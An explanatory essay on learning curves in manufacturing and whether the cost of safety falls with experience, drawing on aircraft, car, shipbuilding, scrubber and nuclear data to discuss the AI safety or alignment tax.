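# When safety gets cheaper with experience, and whether AI safety will

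## What does it mean for the cost of safety to follow a learning curve?

A learning curve is the regular fall in a product's unit cost as the total number ever made grows. Engineers first measured it in aircraft factories between the world wars, and researchers have since fitted it to ships, machine tools, semiconductors and solar cells. In some industries, the cost of making the product safe has also fallen. AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Safety work takes researchers' time and computing power and sometimes causes delays, so developers who compete with one another have a reason to skimp on it. That reason would weaken if safety grew steadily cheaper with practice, as airframes did.

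### The curve and its formula

In 1936 Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence and got a falling curve, which looked like a straight line on logarithmic axes. Even after years of collecting data, he had fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve, a name that came later.

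A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give it as a proportionality between cost and cumulative output. With the cost of the first unit put in, it reads:

c(n) = c(1) · n^(−α)

Here c(n) is the cost of the nth unit, c(1) is the cost of the first, and α is a positive number that sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling n from any starting point multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), a factor called the progress ratio. McNerney and colleagues report a typical value of 0.8, for which α is about 0.32. Engineers call this an 80% curve. Some authors instead use the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−α), which is 20% for an 80% curve. The formula is still in use after ninety years. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the learning-rate form to project what later fusion plants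 might cost.

Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour. On an 80% curve the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the thousandth about 10,800, or 11% of the first. The hours fall more slowly as production continues. They fall by nearly half over the first three doublings, from the first aircraft to the eighth, and by nearly half again over the next three, from the eighth to the sixty-fourth.

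*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) notes that Wright used the average cost of all aircraft built so far, and that J. R. Crawford, working with data from the Second World War, proposed using the cost of the individual unit instead, as the formula above does. In Wright's version, an 80% curve lowers the average for the first two aircraft to 80,000 hours, so the second takes only 60,000. After the first few dozen units, costs fall at practically the same rate in both versions, but anyone comparing published figures has to know which one each author used.

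Boeing's main plant in Seattle is one of the better-documented cases. The five B-17 bombers it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and by August 1944 the figure was 15,316. Mishina's simplest fit to the monthly data gives a progress ratio of about 72%. He considers that estimate biased, and warns more generally that cumulative output and the monthly rate of output usually rise together, so statistics alone can seldom separate the effect of practice from that of scale.

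A cost decline that depends only on time can look like learning. If output doubles every year and cost falls by 20% every year for reasons unrelated to the factory, such as better tools from outside suppliers, a plot of cost against cumulative output will very nearly match an 80% curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits this observation to Sahal in 1979 and adds that cumulative production does in practice grow along a fairly smooth exponential, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. The difference matters for policy because building more units sooner brings no saving if cost falls only with time.

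The ratio also varies. In 1968 the consultancy BCG claimed that costs fall by a consistent 20 to 30% per doubling, across industries and without limit. But *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that Wright found a fall of only 5% per doubling for raw materials. It also discusses later estimates by Dosi and colleagues in which many costs rose with output, though Dosi and colleagues acknowledge that other influences distort those figures. BCG itself said that the fall depends on managers who push for it. In *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), Winfred Hirschmann describes an aircraft subcontractor whose costs levelled off just where its managers expected them to, and began to fall again only after the customer sent a team to show them how to cut costs.

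### Safety cost, safety level and safety tax

When the formula is applied to safety, the vertical axis shows the safety cost, which is the money, time and computing power a developer uses, and the performance it gives up, to reach a given safety level. The safety level is the residual risk that the developer or a regulator allows in the product. A safety cost means little unless the safety level is specified, since a car maker can halve its spending on brakes by fitting worse ones.

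The unit on the horizontal axis also needs to be defined carefully. A unit is one repetition from which somebody can learn, and in AI it might be a training run, a deployed model or a single query. A developer that has trained ten large models must train ten more to reach the next doubling, while its cumulative queries may double every few months. A claim that AI safety is "moving down the curve" is therefore meaningless unless the speaker specifies the unit.

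The parts of a safety cost do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes how well an AI system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can exist. A safety measure can hurt a developer on any of the three. In one of the paper's scenarios, the first project past a certain level of performance gains a decisive advantage, so a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. A safety measure that always took 100 days would be no more useful in that race even if its price fell every year.

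The safety tax is the cost of safety as a share of what the developer spends on capability, meaning on making the system able to do more. A company that spends $100 million on capability and $10 million on safety pays a tax of 10%. The word "tax" fits because the developer could have spent the safety money on capability instead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which developers split their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how they stand against their competitors.

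The cost of alignment is usually called the alignment tax. The researcher Paul Christiano helped popularize the term, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) also uses it. Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax, such as persuading developers or helping them coordinate, and reducing it through technical work. If alignment had a learning curve, some of that reduction would come as a by-product of building and using the systems.

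### Three claims that are easy to run together

The cost of safety follows a learning curve when a fixed level of safety becomes cheaper to reach with experience. People who say that safety improves with experience may mean this, but they may instead mean that accidents become rarer or that safety takes a smaller share of spending.

Accidents can become rarer because somebody pays more to prevent them. An airline that doubles its inspections and halves its accidents has paid for more safety, and no one can tell from its accident record whether inspections got cheaper. If inspections do get cheaper but the airline keeps the savings, the accident rate can stay the same. The number of accidents can also rise while the rate falls, as when accidents per flight halve but flights quadruple, which doubles the number of accidents.

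The cost of a fixed safety level can fall while the safety tax rises, if capability gets cheaper faster. For example, if capability follows an 80% curve and a fixed safety level follows a 90% curve over the same units, each doubling of cumulative units cuts the cost of capability by 20% but the cost of that safety level by only 10%.

| Doublings of cumulative output | Capability cost per unit | Safety cost per unit | Safety tax |
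|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 32.8 | 5.9 | 18% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 32% |

Each doubling multiplies the tax by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. After ten doublings the tax has more than tripled, even though safety costs about a third of what it did. If safety followed a 70% curve instead, the tax would shrink, because each doubling would multiply it by 0.875.

Wright's two curves for aircraft already have this structure. Suppose the first copy of an aeroplane costs equal amounts in labour and raw materials, with labour on the 80% curve and materials on the 95% curve. By the thousandth copy, materials cost 40% less, but their share of the total has risen from half to about 85% because labour costs fell faster. The rising share doesn't mean that the firm has become worse at buying materials.

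The tax can also rise because people come to require a higher safety level. Suppose a developer first spends 10 to keep the risk of a harmful failure at one in a million per use, and after some years of practice the same safety level costs 5. Spending on capability stays at 100 because the developer puts its savings into stronger systems. That safety level means about one harmful failure a year at a million uses a year, but about a thousand at a billion. If the public will accept only one a year, the risk per use has to fall a thousandfold. If the stricter level costs four times what the original level now does, the developer spends 20 on safety. The tax has doubled, even though the original safety level costs half what it did. Growth in use also gives producers the experience that lowers their costs, so it may well cause both the saving and the stricter requirement.

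The safety tax can fall without any learning. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If these agents make a task cost ten times as much, using them for one task in a hundred raises the average cost by 9%, compared with 900% if they are used for every task. The saving may be large, but it comes from using the protection on fewer tasks, not from the protection itself becoming cheaper. It also depends on somebody being able to tell beforehand which tasks are dangerous.

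### When the technology itself keeps changing

A learning curve describes a product that stays much the same while people make more of it. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Safety tax functions* instead considers a technology that grows more powerful. He asks how much investment in safety, S, a dangerous technology requires at each level of investment in capability, C. He measures both in the same inputs, such as dollars or months of researchers' time, so the ratio of S to C is the safety tax at that point.

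According to Cotton-Barratt, some problems have a solution that, once found, can be applied at trivial cost. Error-correcting codes deal with the loss of data on a noisy line, and fire-resistant materials work even in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. For these problems, S stops rising. But in computer security, each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack that defenders have to counter, so S rises for as long as the technology develops. He thinks that most real problems combine the two, with a smaller running cost remaining after the main difficulty is solved.

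Suppose 10 units of safety investment (S) are enough when capability investment (C) is 100, so the safety tax is 10%. If that solution keeps working and S stays at 10, the tax falls to 1% when C reaches 1,000 and to 0.1% when C reaches 10,000. If S has to grow in proportion to C, the tax stays at 10%. If S grows as the square root of C, it rises from 10 to 100 as C goes from 100 to 10,000, and the tax falls from 10% to 1%. A safety problem can therefore stay open indefinitely and still become a minor expense relative to capability investment. S may also have to grow faster than C, in which case no fixed percentage is enough.

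Cotton-Barratt expects the tax, in the typical case, to rise to a peak and then settle at a long-run level. A sudden rise is harder to coordinate around than a gradual one, and just after a large jump in capability, nearly all additional work might have to go into safety for a while. Developers may be more willing to accept a short peak, because they can treat it as a one-off. The long-run level matters because, given enough time, competition will put pressure on any burden that a rival can avoid. He tentatively expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability. If he is right, a tax that ends up low could still be too high to bear in the years when it matters most.

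He adds two complications. First, safety is a matter of degree, so there is a separate curve for each level of risk that people will tolerate. For AI these curves may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Second, his measure of investment combines the one-time cost of research with the cost of applying the results in every system, and he admits that this is untidy. The distinction matters here because repetition can lower the cost of applying a known technique, as it reduced the hours needed to build an airframe, but has no such obvious effect on the cost of finding a new one.

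Wright's curve has repetition on its horizontal axis and Cotton-Barratt's has capability, but a real safety cost depends on both. Suppose cumulative output doubles three times between one generation of a technology and the next. On an 80% curve, learning alone cuts the cost of a fixed safety level to 51% of its former value. If the new generation needs twice as much safety work to stay at that level, the cost comes to 102%, so the extra work cancels all the savings from learning. Even this assumes complete transfer, meaning that every lesson from the old system holds for the new one. With less transfer, the cost is higher.

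### Four conditions

The conditions below for safety costs to fall are drawn from several literatures rather than proved in any one of them, and some of the links between them are inferences. The need for a stable design comes from Wright, who, according to Colasuonno, assumed that the manufacturer makes no major changes during construction, and from Hirschmann, who observes that a new model raises labour to about the level needed for the first unit of the old one. Many units are needed because a learning curve lowers cost by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. Mishina discusses an interpretation in which cumulative output stands for the feedback that engineers receive from the shop floor. That feedback concerned awkward processes and parts, so applying the interpretation to accidents is a further inference. Computer security, as Cotton-Barratt describes it, is the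 example of a hazard that keeps changing.

- The design is stable, so that later units resemble earlier ones closely enough for the old lessons to apply.
- Producers make many units, because a cost that falls by doublings hardly falls at all for something they build only a handful of times.
- People can see failures and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and can trace them to causes that they know how to fix.
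- The threat changes slowly, so that a defence which worked against last year's hazard still works against this year's.

Together these make a learning curve in safety cost likely. They are not strictly necessary, since a safety cost can also fall when a supplier in another industry makes a component cheaper or when someone has a good idea. For example, once a mathematician has found an error-correcting code, it protects every later message at almost no expense, however many messages the line has already carried.

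## Why does repetition lower costs, and what do a stable design and many units contribute?

Wright's formula describes how cost falls but doesn't explain why. Cost falls partly because workers get faster at tasks they have done many times, and partly because engineers and managers study what a factory produces and keep adjusting how it works. Benkard writes in *Learning and Forgetting* that workers' practice matters most in labour-intensive industries such as aircraft and shipbuilding, while adjustments to the process matter most in capital-intensive ones such as chemicals and semiconductors. Neither mechanism explains why each doubling of output should cut cost by about the same percentage. McNerney and colleagues offer an explanation that treats improvement as a search by trial and error.

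### Improvement as trial and error

In their model a technology consists of n components, which may be physical parts or steps in a process. Each component has a cost, and these costs add up to the cost of the whole. One of their examples is the step "move a box across a room", which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Components depend on one another, so changing one alters its own cost and the costs of d − 1 others. Together these d components form a cluster. Improvement consists of repeating four moves:

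1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find its cluster, meaning the component itself and the others whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them all. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

In the simplest case, there is a single component, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the current cost is c, a draw has probability c of being lower, and the lower draws average c/2. Each success therefore halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. One attempt in two succeeds at a cost of 1/2, and one in four at 1/4. Each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so the total number of attempts has to double each time the cost halves, which is a power law with a progress ratio of 50%.

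The same reasoning can be written as a differential equation. A successful attempt lowers the cost c by c/2 on average and happens with probability c, so dc/dt = −(c/2) × c = −c²/2, and the solution falls in proportion to 1/t. This approximation gives the right shape but the wrong constant. The exact average after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), the expected value of the lowest of t random draws.

Larger clusters make success rarer still. With two components, an attempt is like throwing a dart at a square, and it succeeds only if the dart lands in a small triangle at the corner where both costs are low. Halving the current cost shrinks that triangle to a quarter of its area. With three components the square becomes a cube, and halving the cost leaves an eighth of the volume. The next halving then takes about eight times as many attempts, or three doublings instead of one. The progress ratio is about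 79%, very close to the typical 80%. In general, the exponent of the curve is

α = 1/(γd)

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance that a random draw beats a low cost c shrinks as c^γ, so γ = 1 is the case with equal probabilities and a higher γ makes very cheap solutions scarcer. With γ = 1, the size of the cluster makes an enormous difference:

| Cluster size d | Progress ratio | Attempts needed for each halving of cost | Cost left after ten doublings |
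|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 0.1% |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 10% |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many | 50% |

The exponent does not depend on the number of components, n. If each part affects equally few others, a machine with thousands of parts can eventually improve as fast as one with ten, although its slow start lasts longer.

One obvious simplification in the model is that its search is blind, whereas a competent engineer remembers what failed and knows some physics. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. They propose testing the model by comparing engineers' charts of the dependencies within a product with the product's historical learning curve, but they do not run the test, and γ would be hard to measure independently. From a progress ratio of 80%, we can infer only that γd is about 3, which could mean moderately interdependent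 components or isolated ones that are hard to improve. The model therefore offers a plausible explanation for the power law and for why some curves are flatter than others, but its formula remains unconfirmed.

### Bottlenecks and properties of the whole system

In real products, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can become cheaper when somebody tries to change it or another component it depends on. Its best chance of improvement comes from the smallest cluster that contains it. McNerney and colleagues find the size of that cluster for every component and call the largest of these sizes the design complexity, d*. It replaces d in the formula, so α = 1/(γd*). The component that is hardest to improve therefore determines how fast the cost of the entire technology falls in the long run.

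Suppose a product has ten cost items that start out equal. Nine follow the 50% curve from the table and the tenth follows the 93% curve. After ten doublings, the product costs about 5% of its original cost, and the slow item makes up 98% of what remains. From then on, the product's total cost falls only slightly faster than the cost of the slow item.

Bottlenecks also make progress uneven. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. Costs fell fairly smoothly in the design where four components tied for slowest to improve. Where a single component was the bottleneck, costs stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply, because improvements to that component were rare but large, so a plateau in such a design does not show that learning has ended.

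McNerney and colleagues do not discuss safety, but their argument suggests that practice should help most with safety problems that can be fixed by changing one part without affecting the rest. An engineer can improve a smoke detector without changing the building around it. The stopping distance of a loaded lorry depends on its tyres, brakes, suspension and weight, so whoever changes one of them has to check the others, because an improvement to one may lengthen the stopping distance through its effect on another. When a safety property depends on the whole system, every attempt to improve it in effect redraws a large cluster. At d = 10, each further halving takes about a thousand times as many attempts.

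These figures apply only loosely to accidents, because the model needs a quantity that is a sum over components. Small, independent chances of failure add up almost exactly, but some accidents arise from a combination of parts that each work as intended, and a sum over parts misses them. The direction of the result probably still holds, since such interactions make improvement harder. McNerney and colleagues think that engineers could speed up progress by reducing the connections between components. For safety, that would favour devices such as fuses, which an engineer can redesign while changing almost nothing else.

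### What a redesign costs

The dependencies between components stay fixed in the model. A redesign changes them, and some earlier improvements no longer apply. The effect on cost depends on how much experience carries over. Take a factory on an 80% curve that has built 1,000 units and now changes the design:

| Experience that carries over, in units | Cost of the next unit, relative to the very first |
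|---|---|
| 1,000 (no redesign) | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 1 (a fresh start) | 1.00 |

Losing half of its experience sets the factory back by one doubling and raises cost by 25%. Losing 99% sets it back by more than six and a half doublings, and cost more than quadruples. Moderate changes are therefore cheap, and only those that wipe out almost all the experience raise cost severely.

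Repeated redesigns can eventually stop costs from falling from one generation of a product to the next, even though the learning curve still holds within each generation. If the factory redesigns its product after every 1,000 units and keeps half of its experience each time, it will eventually begin each generation with the equivalent of 1,000 units of experience and end it with 2,000. Cost then moves between 0.11 and 0.09 indefinitely. If only 1% carries over, cost starts each generation at about 0.48 and falls to 0.11. The same limit applies to anything produced in generations, including AI models, unless the production runs get longer or the share of experience that carries over increases.

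### How much experience survives in practice

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, tracked defects, rather than costs, in nearly 200,000 cars built at one assembly plant over a production year. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car and reorganised the assembly line, so the plant was in effect starting over. The average car had about 70 defects in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 towards the end of the year. Each doubling of cumulative output cut defects by roughly 19%, very close to the 20% reduction of an 80% curve.

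Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first shift. They did not have to repeat the same learning, and from the outset their cars had slightly fewer defects than the first shift's. The know-how evidently lay more in the plant's equipment and procedures than in individual workers' heads, so absenteeism had little effect on quality.

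Nearly everything the plant had learned carried over to new people, but only part of it carried over to new models, even though they were built on the same platform in the same building. The plant introduced a second model 17 weeks after the first, and its defect rate started far above the first model's and took four weeks to come down to the same level. A third model, a specialised version of the first, never caught up. Over the last 12 weeks of the year it had about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for the other two. Introducing it also raised defects on the first model by almost 30% for a while, probably because it drew attention and staff away.

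Most of these defects were unrelated to safety. But the manufacturer also audited 15 to 20 finished cars a day and graded each fault by severity, and the most severe faults, such as headlights that would not come on, declined fastest. Levitt and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the plant chose which problems to fix first. A fifth of the assembly stations caused more than 80% of the defects, so the plant could focus on a small number of stations.

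Lockheed had a harder time with the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of which it built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Benkard obtained the labour hours for each of the first 238. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first one took. The hours per aircraft then rose to a second peak around the 181st. An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but does not fit the full series.

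Benkard's explanation is that the firm forgot. Orders swung with the airline business, and annual output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft. Lockheed laid off workers when orders were low and often could not get the same people back. A seniority rule in the union contract made this worse, because one vacancy could set off a chain of as many as ten job changes, each of which required retraining. To capture the loss, Benkard let experience decay:

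E(t) = δ · E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of aircraft finished in the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives a month. If δ = 1, nothing is lost and E is cumulative output. Benkard's best estimate of δ is 0.96, so only 61% of the experience survives a year. Allowing for this decay explains about four-fifths of the variation that the ordinary curve does not.

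Under steady production with δ = 0.96, experience stops growing once it equals 25 months of output. At 20 aircraft a year, that is about 42 aircraft, however many the factory has built in total. Producing twice as fast would double this limit and, on Benkard's estimates, eventually lower the labour per aircraft by about 35%. He calculates that a single model would have needed an average of 374,000 hours per aircraft if built at 20 a year, and 325,000 at 40 a year. If experience decays like this, a producer needs many recent units, because old ones add little to its current experience.

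Late in the programme Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard estimates that about 70% of the experience with one version carried over to the other. The first -500 therefore took about 25% more labour than another standard TriStar would have, and building both versions in equal numbers would have kept labour about 11% higher on each. The carry-over estimate is less stable than the others, varying between 70% and 79% with the details of the analysis. Since the -500 arrived while labour hours were already rising, its effects are also hard to separate from those of forgetting.

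Economists disagree about how much organisations forget. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded from data on several organisations that knowledge gained through production decays rapidly. They used the same formula for decaying experience as Benkard, who reports that their estimates, from wartime shipyards, imply an even faster loss than his. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much slower forgetting, and possibly none, when he re-examined American wartime shipbuilding using National Archives records and allowed for changes in the mix of ships.

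The TriStar result has critics too, including Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, whose work Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?* They argue that strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spares explain most of the rise in cost. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, which built a rival to the TriStar. They point out that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. That evidence against forgetting is weaker than it looks, because supervisors kept the lines going during strikes and the workers came back afterwards, whereas laid-off workers often did not. Benkard had also tested for an effect of the 1977 strike and found none. The critics have a better case on parts shortages, though they had no direct data on these at Lockheed and used a proxy. They conclude that forgetting still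 played a role, but a much smaller one.

The evidence that experience is lost between product versions is stronger than the evidence that it is lost over time, since the car plant shows the loss between versions clearly and within weeks. Some variety may nevertheless help. *Conditions That Shape the Learning Curve* reports on 27 regions of the Royal Dutch Mail, which had the same tasks, products and technology but learned at quite different rates. The paper uses 972 observations to test the hypotheses that workers learn more when their tasks vary in related ways, when a moderate share of the workforce is temporary, when there is some slack, and when no other serious problem distracts them.

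*Conditions That Shape the Learning Curve* finds that differences in these four respects account for the differences in learning rates. The fourth fits what happened at the car plant, where launching a new model made an existing one worse.

### Does output cause the decline?

In the trial-and-error model, costs fall with the number of attempts at improvement, and cumulative output is only a stand-in for that number. Time, research spending or factory size might be better stand-ins. A speaker at a National Academies workshop observed that the cost of solar cells in Japan barely moved during basic research and fell quickly only after substantial money went into applied research. The speaker also found that larger factories and larger devices lowered the cost of other renewable technologies. All of these factors tend to grow with output, so a learning curve based on output can include their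 effects.

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that this generally makes learning look stronger than it is. Suppose, as before, that output doubles and cost falls by 20% every year, which looks like an 80% curve. If practice cuts cost by 11% per doubling, and better tools and materials from outside cut it by another 10% a year, a government that pays for one extra doubling in the hope of saving 20% will save only 11%. In two empirical tests, Nordhaus found that estimates of learning changed considerably with the choice of statistical model. Falling costs can also cause output to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

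Data from the Second World War help to avoid both difficulties. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, assembled a very large dataset on American military production. The armed forces ordered what the war required, so low prices were not the main reason for high output. Production also rose and then fell, as INET Oxford notes in a summary of the research, and this weakened the usual link between output and time. The researchers attributed about half of the decline in cost to experience and half to a trend over time.

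If the same split held for an 80% curve, experience alone would give a curve of about 89%, and ten doublings would leave 33% of the original cost instead of 11%. That is still a large saving, but a producer would have to wait for the rest. The trend over time is whatever output did not explain, and it may include research or lessons from other firms.

At the car plant, experience explained the improvement better than the passage of time did. When Levitt and colleagues added a time trend to their analysis, the effect of output became slightly stronger, and the passage of time by itself was associated with slightly more defects. New investment cannot explain the improvement either, because the plant's equipment hardly changed during the year. Even so, they doubt that output alone causes the improvement. Managers may run a new line slowly at first to leave time for solving problems and speed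 it up later, in which case output and quality rise together because of that effort. They think experience gives managers an opportunity to improve, but the improvement still depends on someone acting on it.

The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in great numbers during the Second World War, raise a further doubt, this one about safety. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, studied the records of Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker rose impressively there, but capital per worker also rose and the ships got worse, as measured by the probability that a hull would develop fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Thompson found that these two changes, together with changes in production technology and in the use of capacity, account for virtually all of the increase in output per worker. If he is right, part of the yard's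 apparent learning came from building less safe ships, which a curve of labour hours per ship does not show.

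## Do safety costs in other industries behave as these conditions predict?

The cost records of the Liberty ships combine savings from faster shipbuilding with savings from weaker hulls. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a coal plant's exhaust, are easier to judge because removing pollution is all they do. Engineers can compare the cost of removing the same amount of pollution in different years.

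### Sulphur scrubbers

Burning coal turns its sulphur into sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms people's health and causes acid rain. The most common type of scrubber removes most of this gas from the exhaust by using limestone and water to turn it into a solid such as gypsum. The scrubber comes after the boiler, so engineers can change much of it without redesigning the plant. Operators can also measure how much sulphur dioxide still leaves the chimney.

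Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, used cost studies that the same organisations had repeated over the years. They adjusted each study to the same task of removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5% sulphur. From 1976 onwards, the cost of building a scrubber for this task fell by 11% with each doubling of the world's scrubber capacity. For the catalytic systems that remove nitrogen oxides, another pollutant, the fall was 12%. Both costs fell more slowly than is typical. After five doublings, an 11% fall per doubling leaves 56% of the original cost, compared with 33% for a 20% fall.

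Scrubbers also became cheaper to run. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*, found that the expected cost of operating and maintaining a new scrubber fell by 40% in 13 years, or very roughly 22% per doubling. They attribute the savings in construction to better control of the chemistry, better materials and simpler designs. Many of these improvements came out of long research programmes, so practice was only part of the cause. Lohwasser and Madlener, cited in Healey (2013), *Scaling and Cost Dynamics of Pollution Control Technologies*, estimated the effect of research separately. They put the combined fall at 12.1% per doubling and the part due to practice at 7.1%.

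The evidence for these rates is thin. Healey objects that the 11% figure rests on five data points and on the costs of standardised designs, which may differ from what utilities paid. He also reports that Lange and Bellas, who studied actual installations, found an upward trend in capital costs that was not statistically significant. The estimates are also inconsistent. IEA GHG's *Estimating the Future Trends in the Cost of CO2 Capture Technologies* (2006) gives 11% for scrubbers in its summary and 13% in its main text. For the running costs of nitrogen oxide systems, the summary gives 13% and the main text gives 42%. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a standard scrubber became cheaper after the 1970s, but not to rely on any particular rate.

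Before that, scrubbers had become much more expensive. *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011) reports that the cost of early installations rose as much as fivefold and began to fall only in the 1980s, after a decade of experience. Developers had based their first estimates on small trials and assumed that cheap materials would do. Full-size scrubbers then had problems such as corrosion and scaling, and utilities needed costlier designs that were reliable enough to meet the regulations.

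If a cost rises fivefold and then falls by 11% per doubling of cumulative capacity, it takes almost 14 doublings to return to its starting point, which means capacity has to grow more than 14,000-fold. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase for scrubbers, because the early price was not for a plant that ran dependably and achieved 90% removal. Part of the rise came from discovering what it took to meet the required safety level. But an analyst who fitted a curve in 1975 would have concluded that scrubbers get more expensive with experience, and the 11% curve looks as smooth as it does partly because it starts in 1976.

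Utilities kept buying scrubbers while prices were high because the law gave many of them little choice. A 1979 American rule in effect required one on every new coal plant, and in the 1980s Germany required them on large existing plants as well. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues stress that governments create nearly all the demand for such equipment. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) examines how government action and innovation in sulphur control are related. Without such rules, a product whose price had risen several times over might have disappeared before anyone learned to make it cheaply.

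### Nuclear reactors

There are fewer reactors than scrubbers, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. Healey's growth curves, fitted to national data, level off at about 220 scrubbers in the United States and 118 in Japan. France built 58 reactors of one basic type in its main programme, which is less than two doublings short of the US figure. Having fewer units can slow a fall in costs, but it cannot by itself make costs rise.

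Reactor costs did rise in France, even though conditions there seemed ideal for experience to lower them. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, says the programme had centralised decisions, high standardisation, stable regulation and short construction times. Yet by his figures, reactors finished after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as those from 1974, after inflation. He calls this negative learning, meaning that costs increase with experience, and warns against assuming that large, complex technologies will get cheaper as they spread.

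Later data made the French record look less bad. In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, France's public audit office, released construction costs that Grubler did not have. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* uses them and concludes that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Costs still rose as France moved to larger reactors, but they fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. France built 34 reactors in the 900-megawatt class, 20 in the 1,300-megawatt class and only 4 in the last and largest class, so the number built doubled about five times in the first class and only twice in the last. As at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, results improved with experience on one model and worsened when a new model arrived.

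Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, used French and American data to study the effects of standardisation. They found that experience with a reactor model lowered the cost of later copies, but only when the same architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant and manages its construction, had built the earlier ones. Having fewer different designs under construction at once also shortened building times, which lowered costs. These findings support the condition of a stable design and suggest that the organisation needs some stability too. Innovation was associated with higher construction costs, possibly because inventors were making reactors safer or more powerful rather than cheaper. If so, a curve of construction cost includes the cost of those improvements but not their benefits.

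The same difficulty applies to all the nuclear evidence. The price of a scrubber is a safety cost, but the price of a reactor also covers the turbines, the cooling system and everything else needed to generate electricity. American regulators also kept changing the safety level a reactor had to meet, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Yeh and Rubin report that Cantor and Hewlett found significant learning among firms that managed their own construction, but that new federal rules helped push total costs up anyway. Another study by Hewlett found that the real cost of operating and maintaining American plants rose by about 11% a year from 1975 to 1987, mainly because of new safety rules. At that rate, costs multiply by about 3.5 in twelve years.

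Safety rules do not explain the whole increase in construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) breaks American costs down into their components and finds that later plants of a given design cost more than the first ones. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as the supervision of labour, rather than from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation accounts for only part of that. On recent projects, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work the industry had expected in the same time.

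Nobody can cleanly separate the two causes. If a new rule requires a builder to document every weld, the extra supervisors count as a soft cost, even though the builder hired them because of the rule. Poor site management can also turn a small rule change into months of delay. Construction costs followed a similar pattern for coal plants, which carry no risk of a meltdown. Yeh and Rubin cite work by Joskow and Rose showing that the real construction cost of American coal plants fell in the early and mid-1960s, then rose in the 1970s and 1980s. Environmental and safety rules contributed to that rise too, along with longer construction times and declining productivity.

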